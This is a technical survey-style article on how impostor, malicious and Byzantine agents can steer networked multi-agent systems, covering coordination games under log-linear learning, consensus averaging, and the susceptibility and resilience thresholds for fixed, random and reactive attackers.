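# Adversarial manipulation of distributed decision-making in networked multi-agent systems

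## Local decision rules, networks and kinds of attacker

A networked multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers, such as robots, sensors, power-grid controllers or computer programs, that act separately and exchange information over a network. No member observes the whole system, and each follows a *local decision rule*, a fixed procedure for choosing its next action from what it observes of its neighbours. The behaviour of the whole system emerges from these choices, so an attacker who deceives or takes over a few members may be able to steer others without attacking them directly.

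The alternative is a *central controller*, a single decision-maker that collects every agent's information and sets every agent's action. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems*, explain that under central control one human or machine has all the available information, while in a networked system each decision-maker has some that the others lack. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information*, say that engineers give up the single controller because some tasks are too complex for one agent, and because a network can tolerate individual failures and is easy to reconfigure. But they also point out that a large distributed system has many points of entry for an intruder.

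In *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017), a designer gives each agent its rule before deployment and cannot change it once the system is running. The attacker arrives later and can exploit these fixed rules. If an agent begins to receive signals from a neighbour that does not exist, it will treat them like signals from a real one, unless the designer anticipated that case.

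An attack also differs from an ordinary fault in that an attacker chooses the target, even where the immediate damage looks the same. Pirani and colleagues describe a network in which a single node connects two parts. If one of the n nodes fails at random, the probability that it is the connecting node is 1/n, which is small when n is large. An attacker who has studied the network and wants to split it will target that node.

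### A coordination game on a network

Measuring the damage an attacker does requires a model of what the agents are trying to achieve, and game theory provides one. A game lists each agent's possible actions and gives each agent a payoff for every combination of actions. With two actions each, n agents have 2ⁿ combinations, so these lists grow very quickly as agents are added.

Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013), in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, first presented in 2001, proposed a more compact form, the *graphical game*, to compute equilibria efficiently. The agents sit at the nodes of a network, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. For twenty agents in a ring, with two actions each, one agent's payoff table shrinks from 1,048,576 entries to 8. One agent's action can still affect the entire network, but only if its effects spread from neighbour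 to neighbour.

The *graphical coordination game* is a simple member of this class. Each agent picks one of two conventions, x or y, which might stand for two technical standards or two competing phones. It plays the following game with every neighbour, using the same convention each time, and adds up what it earns.

| | Neighbour plays x | Neighbour plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays x | 1 + α | 0 |
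| Agent plays y | 0 | 1 |

The agent and its neighbour earn the same amount in each cell. The *payoff gain* α > 0 is the extra payoff from matching on x. Everyone prefers matching to not matching, and most prefers to match on x.

Still, "all x" and "all y" are both Nash equilibria, meaning joint actions from which no agent can gain by changing alone. An agent whose d neighbours all play y earns d by playing y and nothing by switching to x, however large α is. If its neighbours all play x, it earns d(1 + α) by playing x and nothing by switching to y. Some networks have other equilibria. For example, suppose there are two groups of four agents, with every pair inside a group linked and a single link between the groups. One group can play x and the other y as long as α is at most 2, because the y agent linked to the other group earns 3 by playing y and would earn only 1 + α by switching.

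The "all x" equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total payoff. The *efficiency* of an outcome is its total payoff as a fraction of that maximum, and "all y" has an efficiency of 1/(1 + α), or about 77 per cent when α = 0.3. The designer therefore wants a local rule that brings the agents to "all x" from any starting point. A rule that always picks the best reply to the neighbours' current actions does not guarantee this, because agents that reach "all y" stay there.

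### Log-linear learning

The rule that most of this literature studies gets round the problem by letting agents make mistakes. *Log-linear learning*, which *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) traces to a 1993 article by the economist Lawrence Blume, works in discrete steps. At each step chance selects one agent, with equal probability for all, and the others repeat their previous actions. The selected agent i works out the payoff Uᵢ(x) that it would get from x and the payoff Uᵢ(y) that it would get from y, given what its neighbours are doing now. It then picks x with probability

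exp(β Uᵢ(x)) / [exp(β Uᵢ(x)) + exp(β Uᵢ(y))]

and picks y otherwise. The *rationality parameter* β is a positive number that governs how strongly payoffs affect the choice. With β near zero the agent is close to tossing a coin. As β grows, it picks the better-paying action almost every time.

If an agent has one neighbour on x and one on y, with α = 0.3 and β = 2, playing x would earn 1.3 and playing y would earn 1. Since exp(2 × 1.3) ≈ 13.46 and exp(2 × 1) ≈ 7.39, the agent picks x with probability 13.46/(13.46 + 7.39), or about 65 per cent. With β = 10, that probability would be 95 per cent.

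Mistakes allow the system to escape the wrong convention. With β = 2, an agent whose two neighbours both play y still tries x about 1.8 per cent of the time. An agent whose two neighbours both play x tries y only about 0.5 per cent of the time, because it would lose more by switching. Over a long run, this difference in error rates determines which convention prevails.

A *potential function* makes this argument exact. It assigns one number to each joint action, in such a way that whenever a single agent changes its action, the number changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. In the coordination game it is easy to write down:

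Φ = (1 + α) × (number of links with x at both ends) + (number of links with y at both ends)

When an agent switches, only its own links change in value, and they change by the amount the agent gains or loses. A game with such a function is an exact potential game. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024) state in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality* that, under log-linear learning in these games, the long-run share of time the system spends in each joint action is proportional to exp(βΦ).

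This follows from the update formula. When two joint actions differ only in what agent i does, the denominator is the same for a move in either direction, because it depends only on the neighbours' actions. The ratio of the two move probabilities is therefore exp(β × the difference in i's payoff), which equals exp(β × the difference in Φ) by the definition of the potential. If the system already spends its time in proportion to exp(βΦ), moves between the two joint actions are equally frequent in both directions. The same is true of every other pair, so the proportions do not change.

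On any connected network, "all x" has the largest Φ, because it gives every link a value of 1 + α, the most a link can have. As β increases, the long-run probability of "all x" approaches 1. Joint actions that keep a positive long-run probability in this limit are called *stochastically stable*. When nobody interferes, "all x" is the only stochastically stable joint action.

Agreement is imperfect when β is finite. In a ring of ten agents with α = 0.3 and β = 2, the formula gives "all x" about 89 per cent of the time. "All y" is about 400 times rarer, and for most of the remaining time a few agents choose y while the rest choose x. Raising β makes these deviations less common, but it also makes escape from "all y" very slow. At β = 10, an agent with two neighbours on y tries x roughly twice in a billion updates. Stochastic stability describes only the very long run, and a system can fail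 its users well before then.

Zhang and Vasconcelos study a closely related game about joining a shared task and prove that adding a link raises the long-run probability of the best joint action at any given β. In the limit of infinite rationality, however, connectivity affects how fast the agents reach an outcome but not which outcome they reach, according to *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026).

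All of this assumes that every agent follows the rule and acts on its real payoffs. Without interfering with the rule, an attacker can add a false neighbour to change the payoffs an agent perceives, and the same rule may then lead to a different convention.

### Repeated averaging

A second family of rules deals with quantities instead of conventions. Sensors may need a common temperature reading, or robots a common heading. Each agent starts with a number, sends it to its neighbours, and replaces it at every step with a weighted average of its own number and those it has received:

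xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is agent j's value at time t and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to it. The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and LeBlanc and colleagues also require each to stay above a fixed positive number, so that no neighbour's influence approaches zero. The aim is *consensus*, where all normal agents agree on one value.

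Suppose three agents in a line start with the values 10, 16 and 28, and at each step every agent replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. The values are 13, 18 and 22 after one step, and 15.5, 17.7 and 20 after two. They eventually settle at about 17.7, while the mean of the starting values is 18. The middle agent's starting value gets 3/7 of the final weight, compared with 2/7 for each of the others, because two other agents use its value in their averages.

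The averaging rule has no equivalent of the payoff gain, since it treats no number as "better", and it involves no chance. An average always lies within the range of its inputs, so the agents' values stay between the lowest and highest starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues base their standard of success on this property. Despite an attack, the normal agents must eventually agree, and their values must never leave the range in which the normal agents began. This standard is fairly modest, because an attacker can drag the sensors to the top of their honest range without violating it. That is tolerable if the honest readings are close together, but much less so if they are far apart.

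### What the attacker can do

Attackers in this field differ mainly in what they control. In the weakest form of control, the attacker plants a node, called an *impostor*, beside an agent. The impostor looks like an ordinary neighbour and always plays the attacker's action. In the model of Brown and colleagues, if the impostor plays y, the agent appears to earn an extra payoff of 1 whenever it also plays y. The agent still chooses its own action using its usual decision rule. The impostor is not a member of the system, and anything it appears to earn does not count towards the total payoff.

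Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019) consider a stronger attacker in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, one that can force selected agents to choose x or y permanently. They compare this to surrounding each such agent with an unlimited number of impostors. The fixed agents still influence their neighbours, but unlike impostors, they are real members whose payoffs count.

Paarporn and colleagues measure efficiency against the best total payoff still attainable after the attack, so their damage figures leave out the harm the attacker did by fixing some agents' choices. Suppose a central agent has three neighbours, and the attacker has fixed two of them on y and one on x. With α below 1, the centre's best choice is y, which gives a total payoff of 4. This outcome scores 100 per cent, although the four agents could have earned 6(1 + α), or 7.8 with α = 0.3, before the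 attack. The measure is still a fair test of the decision rule, since the rule produced the best outcome available.

In research on averaging, the attacker usually controls some agents outright, and researchers classify attackers by what those agents can send. A *malicious* agent can depart from the update rule in any way but sends the same value to all its neighbours. A *Byzantine* agent can also send different values to different neighbours, for example 10 to one and 30 to another. LeBlanc and colleagues describe this capacity for deceit as the only difference between the two, so every malicious agent is also Byzantine, but not the other way round.

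The means of communication often determines which model of attacker applies. A node with a separate line to each neighbour can give them conflicting information, which is hard to do if it broadcasts by radio or if the others observe its position by camera. Published definitions of a malicious agent can seem to conflict. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent as sending its "true state value", whereas Pirani and colleagues refer to incorrect but consistent values. The two descriptions agree because the agent's state is whatever number it has decided to adopt.

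The simplest malicious agent is a *stubborn* one, which never changes its value. It resembles the fixed agent of the coordination game, and Liao and colleagues warn that a single stubborn agent can bring all the others to a value it chooses.

Consensus researchers tend to assume that malicious and Byzantine agents may know the full network, every agent's rule and current value, and one another's plans. *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) likewise assumes omniscient attackers. This assumption is sensible for proving a defence, because a rule that withstands an omniscient attacker also withstands one who knows less. It is less informative about danger, because a proof that some attack would succeed does not show that a real intruder with partial knowledge of the network would find it.

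### How many attackers, and where

A guarantee also needs a limit on how many agents the attacker can affect. In the coordination game, the natural measure is k, the number of agents the attacker can influence, or the fraction γ = k/n. Research on averaging instead uses F, the number of misbehaving agents that a rule is built to tolerate. The designer does not control k, so F is an assumption that may be wrong.

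The limit can apply to the whole network or to each neighbourhood. Under the *F-total* model, the network contains at most F misbehaving agents. Under the *F-local* model, each normal agent has at most F misbehaving neighbours. Any set of misbehaving agents that satisfies the F-total limit also satisfies the F-local one, but an F-local set can contain far more than F agents. For example, if two adjacent agents in a ring of twelve are normal and the other ten misbehave, each normal agent has only one misbehaving neighbour, so the set is 1-local.

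Liao and colleagues define the F-local model more strictly by applying the limit to the neighbours of every agent, including hostile agents. Under their definition, the same ring can hold at most six attackers. A claim that a rule survives "F-local attacks" can therefore cover quite different numbers of hostile agents, depending on the definition.

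## How an impostor neighbour changes the agreed convention

A few false neighbours can move the whole coordination game from the better convention, x, to the worse one, y. Borowski and Marden (2015) introduced this attack in *Understanding the influence of adversaries in distributed systems*, and Brown and colleagues later worked out when it succeeds. The attacker promotes y, as an advertiser might promote a competing product, by planting one impostor beside each agent in a set S of k agents. The attacker considered here knows the whole network and the payoff gain α, and keeps S fixed. Attackers that move between agents or pick them at random need a separate analysis.

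Each impostor adds 1 to its agent's apparent payoff for y. For an agent on a ring, with α = 0.3 and β = 2, log-linear learning then gives these chances of picking y:

| Real neighbours' actions | Without an impostor | With an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Both play x | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| One plays x, one plays y | 35% | 80% |
| Both play y | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The attack also reaches agents outside S. Suppose an agent in S switches to y, and its neighbour has no impostor. That neighbour used to see two agents on x and now sees one on x and one on y, so its chance of picking y rises from 0.5 per cent to 35 per cent. The attacker never contacted it, and the payoffs it responds to are real. If it switches too, the next agent along faces the same choice.

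### The altered potential

The potential function from the previous section needs one more term to account for the impostors:

Φ_S = (1 + α) × (number of links with x at both ends) + (number of links with y at both ends) + (number of agents in S that play y)

When an agent in S changes from x to y, its apparent payoff changes by 1 more than it would have without the impostor, and so does Φ_S. The impostor never changes its own action, so Φ_S needs no other adjustment. The agents therefore still perceive an exact potential game. In the long run, they play each joint action for a share of time proportional to exp(βΦ_S), and the stochastically stable joint actions are those that maximize Φ_S.

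Let m be the number of real links. "All x" has a potential of (1 + α)m, and "all y" has a potential of m + k. "All y" is therefore ahead when

m + k > (1 + α)m, which is the same as k > αm, or α < k/m.

Each link is worth α more under x, and each impostor adds 1 under y. The impostors' locations don't affect this comparison.

A ring of ten agents has ten links. With α = 0.3, "all x" has a potential of 13. Three impostors raise the potential of "all y" to 13, a tie, and a fourth raises it to 14. With β = 2 and the four impostors spread evenly, the formula predicts "all y" about 59 per cent of the time and "all x" about 8 per cent. Without the attack, it predicts "all x" about 89 per cent of the time.

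Some of the victims would not notice a loss. Under "all y", an agent with an impostor earns 2 but appears to earn 3, which is more than the 2.6 it would earn under "all x" without one. The six agents without impostors can see that they earn 2, but none of them can do better by switching alone.

### When the whole network switches

Even if "all y" has a higher potential than "all x", it may not be stochastically stable, because a mixture of the two conventions may have a higher potential than both. Brown and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every mixture. Here, N is the set of all agents, and d(A, B) is the number of links with one end in A and the other in B, counting each link once.

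Start from "all x" and imagine that some group T switches to y. It loses 1 + α on every link to the agents outside T and α on every link inside T, but it gains 1 for each impostor attached to it. "All x" is the only stochastically stable joint action exactly when this is a net loss for every non-empty group T:

α > (|T ∩ S| − d(T, N∖T)) / d(T, N)

The numerator is the number of impostors attached to T minus the number of links leaving T. The denominator is the number of links that touch T.

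The condition for "all y" imagines a group R that holds out on x while everyone else plays y. By holding out, R gains α on each of its internal links. It loses 1 on each link to the rest of the network and 1 for each impostor attached to it. "All y" is the only stochastically stable joint action exactly when holding out is a net loss for every non-empty group R:

α < (d(R, N∖R) + |R ∩ S|) / d(R, R)

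In a connected network, a group with no internal links always loses by holding out, so the condition only needs checking for groups with internal links. If R is the whole network, the right-hand side is k/m. Brown and colleagues conclude that when α is k/m or more, k impostors can never make "all y" the sole stable outcome in any network, wherever the attacker places them.

The earlier example of two groups of four joined by a single link, with 13 links in total, shows why the other conditions matter. With α = 0.3 and four impostors, "all y" has a potential of 17 and "all x" has 16.9. But if the attacker puts all four impostors in one group, the potential is highest, at 17.8, when that group plays y and the other stays on x. If the attacker puts two in each group, "all y" has the highest potential.

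Checking the theorem by listing groups quickly becomes impractical. A network of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, which is more than a billion for n = 30. An attacker looking for the best place for ten impostors would have to repeat the check for about 30 million choices of S. Brown and colleagues describe the computation as at least exponential in n, but this applies to the listing method and does not prove that the problem itself is hard. For a given S, finding the joint action with the largest Φ_S is a minimum-cut problem, because each link on which agents disagree carries a fixed penalty, and fast algorithms can solve such problems. Choosing S well is a separate problem that these algorithms do not solve.

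### Susceptibility and resilience

Brown and colleagues measure a network's exposure to a given type of attacker with two values of the payoff gain α. If α is below the *susceptibility*, the attacker can choose S so that "all y" is the only stochastically stable joint action. If α is above the *resilience* threshold, "all x" remains the only stochastically stable joint action whatever the attacker does. The susceptibility can never exceed the resilience threshold, but it can be far below it.

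When α lies between the susceptibility and the resilience threshold, the attacker cannot convert everyone but can still do damage. In the network of two groups, with a fixed attacker who has four impostors, the susceptibility is 4/13 (about 0.31) and the resilience threshold is 3/7 (about 0.43). At α = 0.35, the attacker can still convert one group by concentrating all four impostors there. The resulting mixture has a potential of 18.1, compared with 17.55 for "all x" and 17 for "all y". The agents then earn about 80 per cent of the highest possible total, a loss that a designer who checked only the susceptibility would miss.

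The gap is much wider on a long ring. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, calculate what it takes to keep a stretch of L neighbouring agents on y when the agents on either side play x. The stretch must contain at least

⌈α(L + 1)⌉ + 2

agents with impostors, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The stretch touches L + 1 links, on each of which its agents forgo α, and the extra 2 makes up for the two links at the ends on which they now disagree with their neighbours. The impostors must also be suitably spread within the stretch, or part of it will go back to x. With α = 0.25, a stretch of nine agents needs five impostors.

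With α = 0.3, four neighbouring agents with an impostor each are enough to hold such a stretch in a ring of any length. Four impostors can therefore stop "all x" from being stable in a ring of 1,000 agents, although they would convert only a tiny part of it. Converting the whole ring takes more than 300 impostors.

### Why the impostors must be spread around a ring

A ring of n agents has n links, so the general limit k/m becomes k/n. Brown and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach this limit, so a ring's susceptibility to a fixed attacker is exactly k/n.

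The attacker needs to spread the impostors evenly, so that any run of t neighbouring agents contains at most kt/n of them, rounded up. (The published inequality has an off-by-one slip in how it labels these runs, but the proof uses the version given here.) Suppose α is below k/n, and take any mixture in which t agents play y in p separate runs. The x agents also form p runs, so there are n − t − p links with x at both ends and t − p with y at both ends. The potential is

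(1 + α)(n − t − p) + (t − p) + (number of y agents with impostors).

Rounding up adds less than 1 in each run, so the y agents have fewer than kt/n + p impostors between them. The p in this bound cancels the −p in the middle term, and the potential must be less than

(1 + α)(n − t − p) + t + kt/n.

Since α is less than k/n and n − t − p is at most n − t, this is no more than

(1 + k/n)(n − t) + (1 + k/n)t = n + k,

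which is the potential of "all y". Every mixture therefore has a lower potential than "all y". So does "all x", because n(1 + α) is also less than n + k.

If the attacker places all the impostors side by side, the agents in S adopt convention y. Each further agent that switches lowers the potential by α, except the last, which already has y on both sides and raises it by 2. For y to spread around the whole ring, this gain must exceed the total loss from the other n − k − 1 agents without impostors, so α must be below 2/(n − k − 1) as well as below k/n.

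On the ring of ten with four impostors, 2/(n − k − 1) and k/n are both 0.4, so the attacker loses nothing by bunching the impostors together. Spacing matters more on longer rings. On a ring of 20 with α = 0.2, six impostors side by side give "all y" a potential of 26 and "all x" 24, but the mixture in which only those six agents play y has 26.6. If the attacker spreads the six impostors evenly, no mixture exceeds 24.4, and "all y" has the highest potential. On a ring of 1,000, 300 impostors in a single block convert everyone only if α is below about 0.003, whereas 300 evenly spread impostors do so at any α below 0.3.

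The attacker must therefore know the order of the agents around the ring, and k/n describes an attack that fully uses this knowledge.

### Sparse and dense networks

The limit k/m suggests that networks with more links are harder to convert. Each extra link adds α to the lead that "all x" has before counting the impostors, and the attacker has to match the total lead. The table below shows how many impostors the attacker needs in four networks of ten agents, with α = 0.3.

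| Network | Links | Potential of "all x" | Impostors needed for "all y" to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 9 | 11.7 | 3 |
| Ring | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Ring with two neighbours on each side | 20 | 26 | 7 |
| Every pair linked | 45 | 58.5 | 14 |

In the line and both rings, well-placed impostors in these numbers also beat every mixture. The attack on the fully linked network is impossible in this model because there are only ten agents and each can have at most one impostor.

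Paarporn and colleagues find the same pattern in large rings where every agent has h neighbours on each side. Such a ring has hn links, so the limit k/m becomes γ/h, where γ is the fraction of agents with impostors. They show that a fixed attacker who does not know the network does no harm when γ is below hα, and that rings with h = 1 are the most vulnerable. Density helps even when nobody attacks. For networks where every agent has K neighbours, *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* gives an upper bound on the rationality β needed for a given reliability that falls in proportion to 1/K.

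Part of the protection comes from the limit of one impostor per agent. Collins and Brown (2020), in *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, let the attacker attach several impostors to the same agent. They also give each agent a small private cost p for playing y. In a connected part of the network with m links and n agents, the attacker then needs ⌈αm + pn⌉ impostors for "all y" to match or overtake "all x". With 14 impostors, the attacker could now overcome the fully linked network of ten at α = 0.3 if p were close to zero. But Collins and Brown assume that all the agents in a connected part settle on the same convention, and so leave out mixtures. The number of impostors needed still grows with the number of links, but an attacker with enough impostors can now overcome even a dense network.

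Counting links can also mislead, because a network may be dense in one place and sparse in another. Brown and colleagues leave open whether k/m is the exact susceptibility of networks other than rings, but a small example shows that it isn't in general. Suppose ten agents are all linked to one another, and a line of ten more is attached by a single link. The network has 55 links, so with 19 impostors the limit is 19/55, or about 0.35. The dense group has 45 internal links, one link to the outside and at most ten impostors, so by the theorem it can keep to x whenever α is above 11/45, or about 0.24. Judging by the link count alone, an attacker could take the whole network at α = 0.3, but it cannot take the dense half.

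Adding a link can even help the attacker. In the earlier example of two groups of four, with all four impostors in one group and α = 0.2, the other group stays on x when one link joins the groups, because that mixture has a potential of 17.2 and "all y" has 17. A second link between the groups raises "all y" to 18 but adds nothing to the mixture, because the agents it connects disagree. The other group therefore switches to y as well. Extra links make the better convention more valuable, but they also expose more agents to neighbours that the attacker has already converted, so a designer has to consider where to add them.

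### How far the prediction reaches

Brown and colleagues tested the k/n result numerically on a ring of three agents with one impostor, where the threshold is 1/3. At α = 0.25, the long-run share of agents on y rose towards 100 per cent as β increased, while at α = 0.375 it fell. This agrees with the theorem, though three agents is a very small test case.

Raising β makes the attacker's eventual success more certain but also delays it, perhaps beyond the life of the system. Before y can spread from "all x", an agent in S has to try y while both its real neighbours play x. Such an agent does so in about 4 per cent of its updates at β = 2, but only about once in nine million updates at β = 10. Brown and colleagues simulated a ring of ten with β = 2, counted the updates before the agents first reached "all y", and concluded that stochastic stability is a poor guide to short-term behaviour. An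 operator therefore cannot use a threshold on α to work out how long there is to respond.

The model behind the formula k/n also assumes that every agent has the same payoff gain and the same β, and that there are only two conventions. Real populations vary, and *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies how differences in attitude to risk can leave a population polarised even without an attacker. In such a population, the agents most willing to switch might be better targets than evenly spaced ones. If there were a third convention, an attacker might do more harm by splitting the agents than by promoting a single alternative.

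Brown and colleagues deliberately study a system with no countermeasures against impostors, which is perhaps their most consequential assumption. An operator with a list of legitimate members could remove some impostors before y spread, but an agent that sees only its neighbours' actions may be unable to tell an impostor from a real neighbour that prefers y.

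## Attackers that move and attackers that know the network

An attacker can move its impostors at every step to contact a different few agents, either at random or in response to what the agents are doing. Brown and colleagues analyse both cases. The potential function no longer helps, because an agent's apparent payoffs now depend on where the impostors are at that moment as well as on what the agents play. They instead base their analysis on how unlikely each individual switch is.

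### The resistance of a switch

Under log-linear learning, an agent that would lose r in payoff by switching actions does so with a probability that shrinks roughly like exp(−βr) as β grows. The number r is the *resistance* of the switch. If the new action's payoff is at least as high as the old one's, the resistance is zero, and the switch stays reasonably likely however large β becomes.

On a ring with α between 0 and 1, the resistances are as follows.

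| Agent's two neighbours | x to y, no impostor | x to y, impostor | y to x, no impostor | y to x, impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play x | 2 + 2α | 1 + 2α | 0 | 0 |
| One plays x, one plays y | α | 0 | 0 | 1 − α |
| Both play y | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

An agent with one neighbour playing x, one playing y, and an impostor posing as a y player would earn 1 + α from x and appear to earn 2 from y. It therefore moves to y with zero resistance, and moving back to x has a resistance of 1 − α. Without the impostor, the move to x has zero resistance.

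Probabilities multiply along a sequence of switches, so resistances add up. Suppose "all x" and "all y" are the only joint actions that the agents cannot leave by zero-resistance switches. The one that is harder to leave is stochastically stable, meaning the one whose lowest-resistance path to the other has the higher total resistance. If there are more such resting points, each one's score is the lowest total resistance of a set of paths that leads to it from all the others, and the resting point with the lowest score is stochastically stable. Brown and colleagues take this method from the economist H. Peyton Young.

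### An attacker that moves at random

The least informed attacker picks k agents at random before every update and connects an impostor to each. This attacker needs to know little more than the number of agents.

To leave "all x", one agent must pick y while both its neighbours play x. The resistance of this step is lowest, at 1 + 2α, when the agent has an impostor beside it. Each of its neighbours then has one neighbour playing x and one playing y. Eventually one of them updates with an impostor beside it and switches to y with zero resistance, and y can spread around the ring in this way with no further resistance.

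To leave "all y", one agent must pick x while both its neighbours play y, which costs 2 if it has no impostor. The rest is free again, because the agents next to it will at some point update without an impostor. "All y" is therefore harder to leave, and stochastically stable, when 1 + 2α is less than 2, which means that α is below 1/2. (One line of the preprint's proof swaps the two costs, but its lemma on resistances and its conclusion agree with the figures here.)

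The same two numbers show why no potential function exists. Suppose two neighbouring agents, A and B, are both on x, with an x agent on A's other side and a y agent on B's. If A switches to y, then B switches to y, then A switches back to x, then B switches back to x, the total resistance is 1 + 2α. If B goes first each time, the total is 2. With a potential function, both orders would have the same total resistance.

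The threshold of 1/2 does not depend on k. As long as k is between 1 and n − 1, every agent sometimes has an impostor and sometimes doesn't, and k affects only how often. Brown and colleagues prove that the same holds on any network, so one randomly moving impostor has the same threshold as n − 1 of them. The threshold does depend on the network. For ten agents who are all linked to one another, adding up the resistances gives a threshold of 1/9, compared with 1/45 for a single fixed impostor.

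This is a strange result, and it depends heavily on the limit of large β. On a ring, when β is large, the time spent in "all y" divided by the time spent in "all x" is approximately

(k/(n − k))ⁿ⁻¹ × exp(β(1 − 2α)).

The first factor comes from the free switches. At the edge of a run of y agents, the next x agent has an impostor with probability k/n and the last y agent lacks one with probability (n − k)/n, so the run tends to shrink when there are few impostors. With n = 10 and k = 1, the first factor is about 1 in 387 million. At α = 0.4, below the threshold, the second factor makes up for this only when β is above about 99, and at that β the agents would take more than 10⁷⁷ updates to leave "all x". The reverse happens with nine random impostors at α = 0.6, where "all x" should win but "all y" stays ahead until β reaches about 99. The number of impostors therefore matters a great deal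 at any β a designer might plausibly choose.

Brown and colleagues confirmed the threshold on their ring of three agents. At α = 0.375, where a fixed impostor fails, the share of agents on y grew with β when the impostor moved at random. The first factor is only 1/4 in a ring this small, so the effect shows at moderate β.

### An attacker that reacts to the agents' choices

A more capable attacker watches every agent's action and moves its impostors in response. With one impostor, its threshold on a ring of n agents is again 1/2. The threshold rises to 2/3 with two impostors and to (n − 1)/n with any number from three to n − 1. On a ring of 1,000 agents, three mobile impostors can make "all y" stochastically stable at any α below 0.999, while three fixed ones would need α below 0.003.

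Three impostors are enough because of where the attacker places them. At any moment, it finds the longest run of agents playing x. It places one impostor beside an agent at one end of that run, who then switches to y with zero resistance. It places the other two beside the y agents on either side of the run, which raises the resistance to their switching to x from 0 to 1 − α.

Leaving "all x" still costs 1 + 2α, and y then spreads freely. For x to take over from "all y", the first agent pays 2, because the attacker cannot cover everyone. Each of the next n − 2 agents pays 1 − α, and the last one, with x on both sides, switches for free. "All y" is therefore stable when

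1 + 2α < 2 + (n − 2)(1 − α),

which simplifies to α < (n − 1)/n. Starting two separate runs of x, so that one is unguarded, costs at least 4, which is more than 1 + 2α for any α below 1.

A fourth impostor changes neither side of the inequality. Each agent can have only one impostor, so leaving "all x" always means a loss of at least 1 + 2α, and guarding an agent at the edge of an x run adds at most 1 − α.

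With only two impostors, the attacker cannot guard both ends and also advance. Its best strategy is to guard a lone x agent on both sides, which adds a single 1 − α to the cost of x's return, and to attack once the run gets longer. Setting 1 + 2α equal to 3 − α then gives the threshold α = 2/3. With one impostor, the attacker can only attack, so it does no better than at random.

For a ring of ten agents, the attacker can make "all y" stochastically stable when α is below these values:

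| Impostors k | Fixed | Moving at random | Reacting to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving impostors at random works better than fixing them in well-chosen positions when the attacker can reach fewer than half the agents, but the fixed attack works better when the attacker can reach more. Fixed impostors keep the agents they have converted, while randomly moving ones leave gaps that allow x to return.

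The reacting attacker's advantage also depends on large β. Its two guards can contain only one run of x at a time, so the argument holds only if new runs are rare. On a ring of 1,000 with β = 2, agents inside a run of y try x often enough that many runs of x would grow simultaneously.

### How long the agents hold out

To compare the attackers over shorter periods, Brown and colleagues used their simulations of a ring of ten agents at β = 2. They started them in "all x" and averaged the time to reach "all y" over many runs, for each k from 1 to 9 and for five values of α from 0.2 to 0.6.

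The reacting attacker was the fastest. With few impostors and a large α, it needed at most a tenth of the time the others needed. It gained most from the third impostor and much less from additional ones, as expected from the thresholds. The fixed and random attackers were hard to tell apart, though with one impostor and α of 0.4 or more, the fixed attacker took at least twice as long. That difference is modest, since in theory one of them succeeds at α = 0.4 and the other fails. As k approached n, all three took about the same time.

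With a single random impostor, the agents held out nearly a hundred times longer at α = 0.6 than at α = 0.4. The resistance of the first switch accounts for only a factor of about 2.2. Most of the rest comes from the spread of y, which is unimpeded only in the limit of large β. At β = 2, an agent at the edge of a run of y picks y in about 36 per cent of its updates when α = 0.4, and in about 28 per cent when α = 0.6. This difference compounds because y has to advance many times to get around the ring.

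These times also measure only the first arrival at "all y". With finite β, the agents eventually visit every joint action, including those they soon leave, so an attacker that gets them to "all y" quickly may not be able to keep them there.

Work on log-linear learning without an attacker gives some idea of how the waiting times grow. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) treats a ring on which neither convention has an advantage, which here means α = 0. The agents come close to their long-run behaviour after at most on the order of exp(2β) × n log n updates. The exponential factor is about 55 at β = 2 and about 485 million at β = 10.

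*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) studies what the agents do in the meantime. When β is large compared with log n, they quickly settle into a pattern that lasts a very long time but is not the long-run one. If neither convention has an advantage, the pattern depends essentially on how many agents began on each convention, not on where they were. An attacker present at the start could therefore do far more than one who arrives after the agents have agreed on x, although a stochastic stability analysis gives the same result for both.

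In *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the convergence time for potential games in general. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, their bound grows as exp(4β). The required β grows with the number of agents, so the bound is exponential in that number. They argue that no general result can avoid this exponential growth, because one that did would efficiently solve an NP-complete problem. Their proof assumes at least four actions per agent, so it does not cover the choice between x and y. They also show that the guarantee holds under small errors in the payoffs agents observe, but an impostor adds a full unit, always in the same direction, which is not a small error in that sense.

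A designer might respond by keeping β low, so that the agents can recover quickly from a bad start. The cost is reliability, for which *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* gives a guarantee on networks where every agent has K neighbours. Rewritten for the game between x and y, it puts the long-run probability of "all x" at no less than

[1 / (1 + exp(−αβK/2))]ⁿ.

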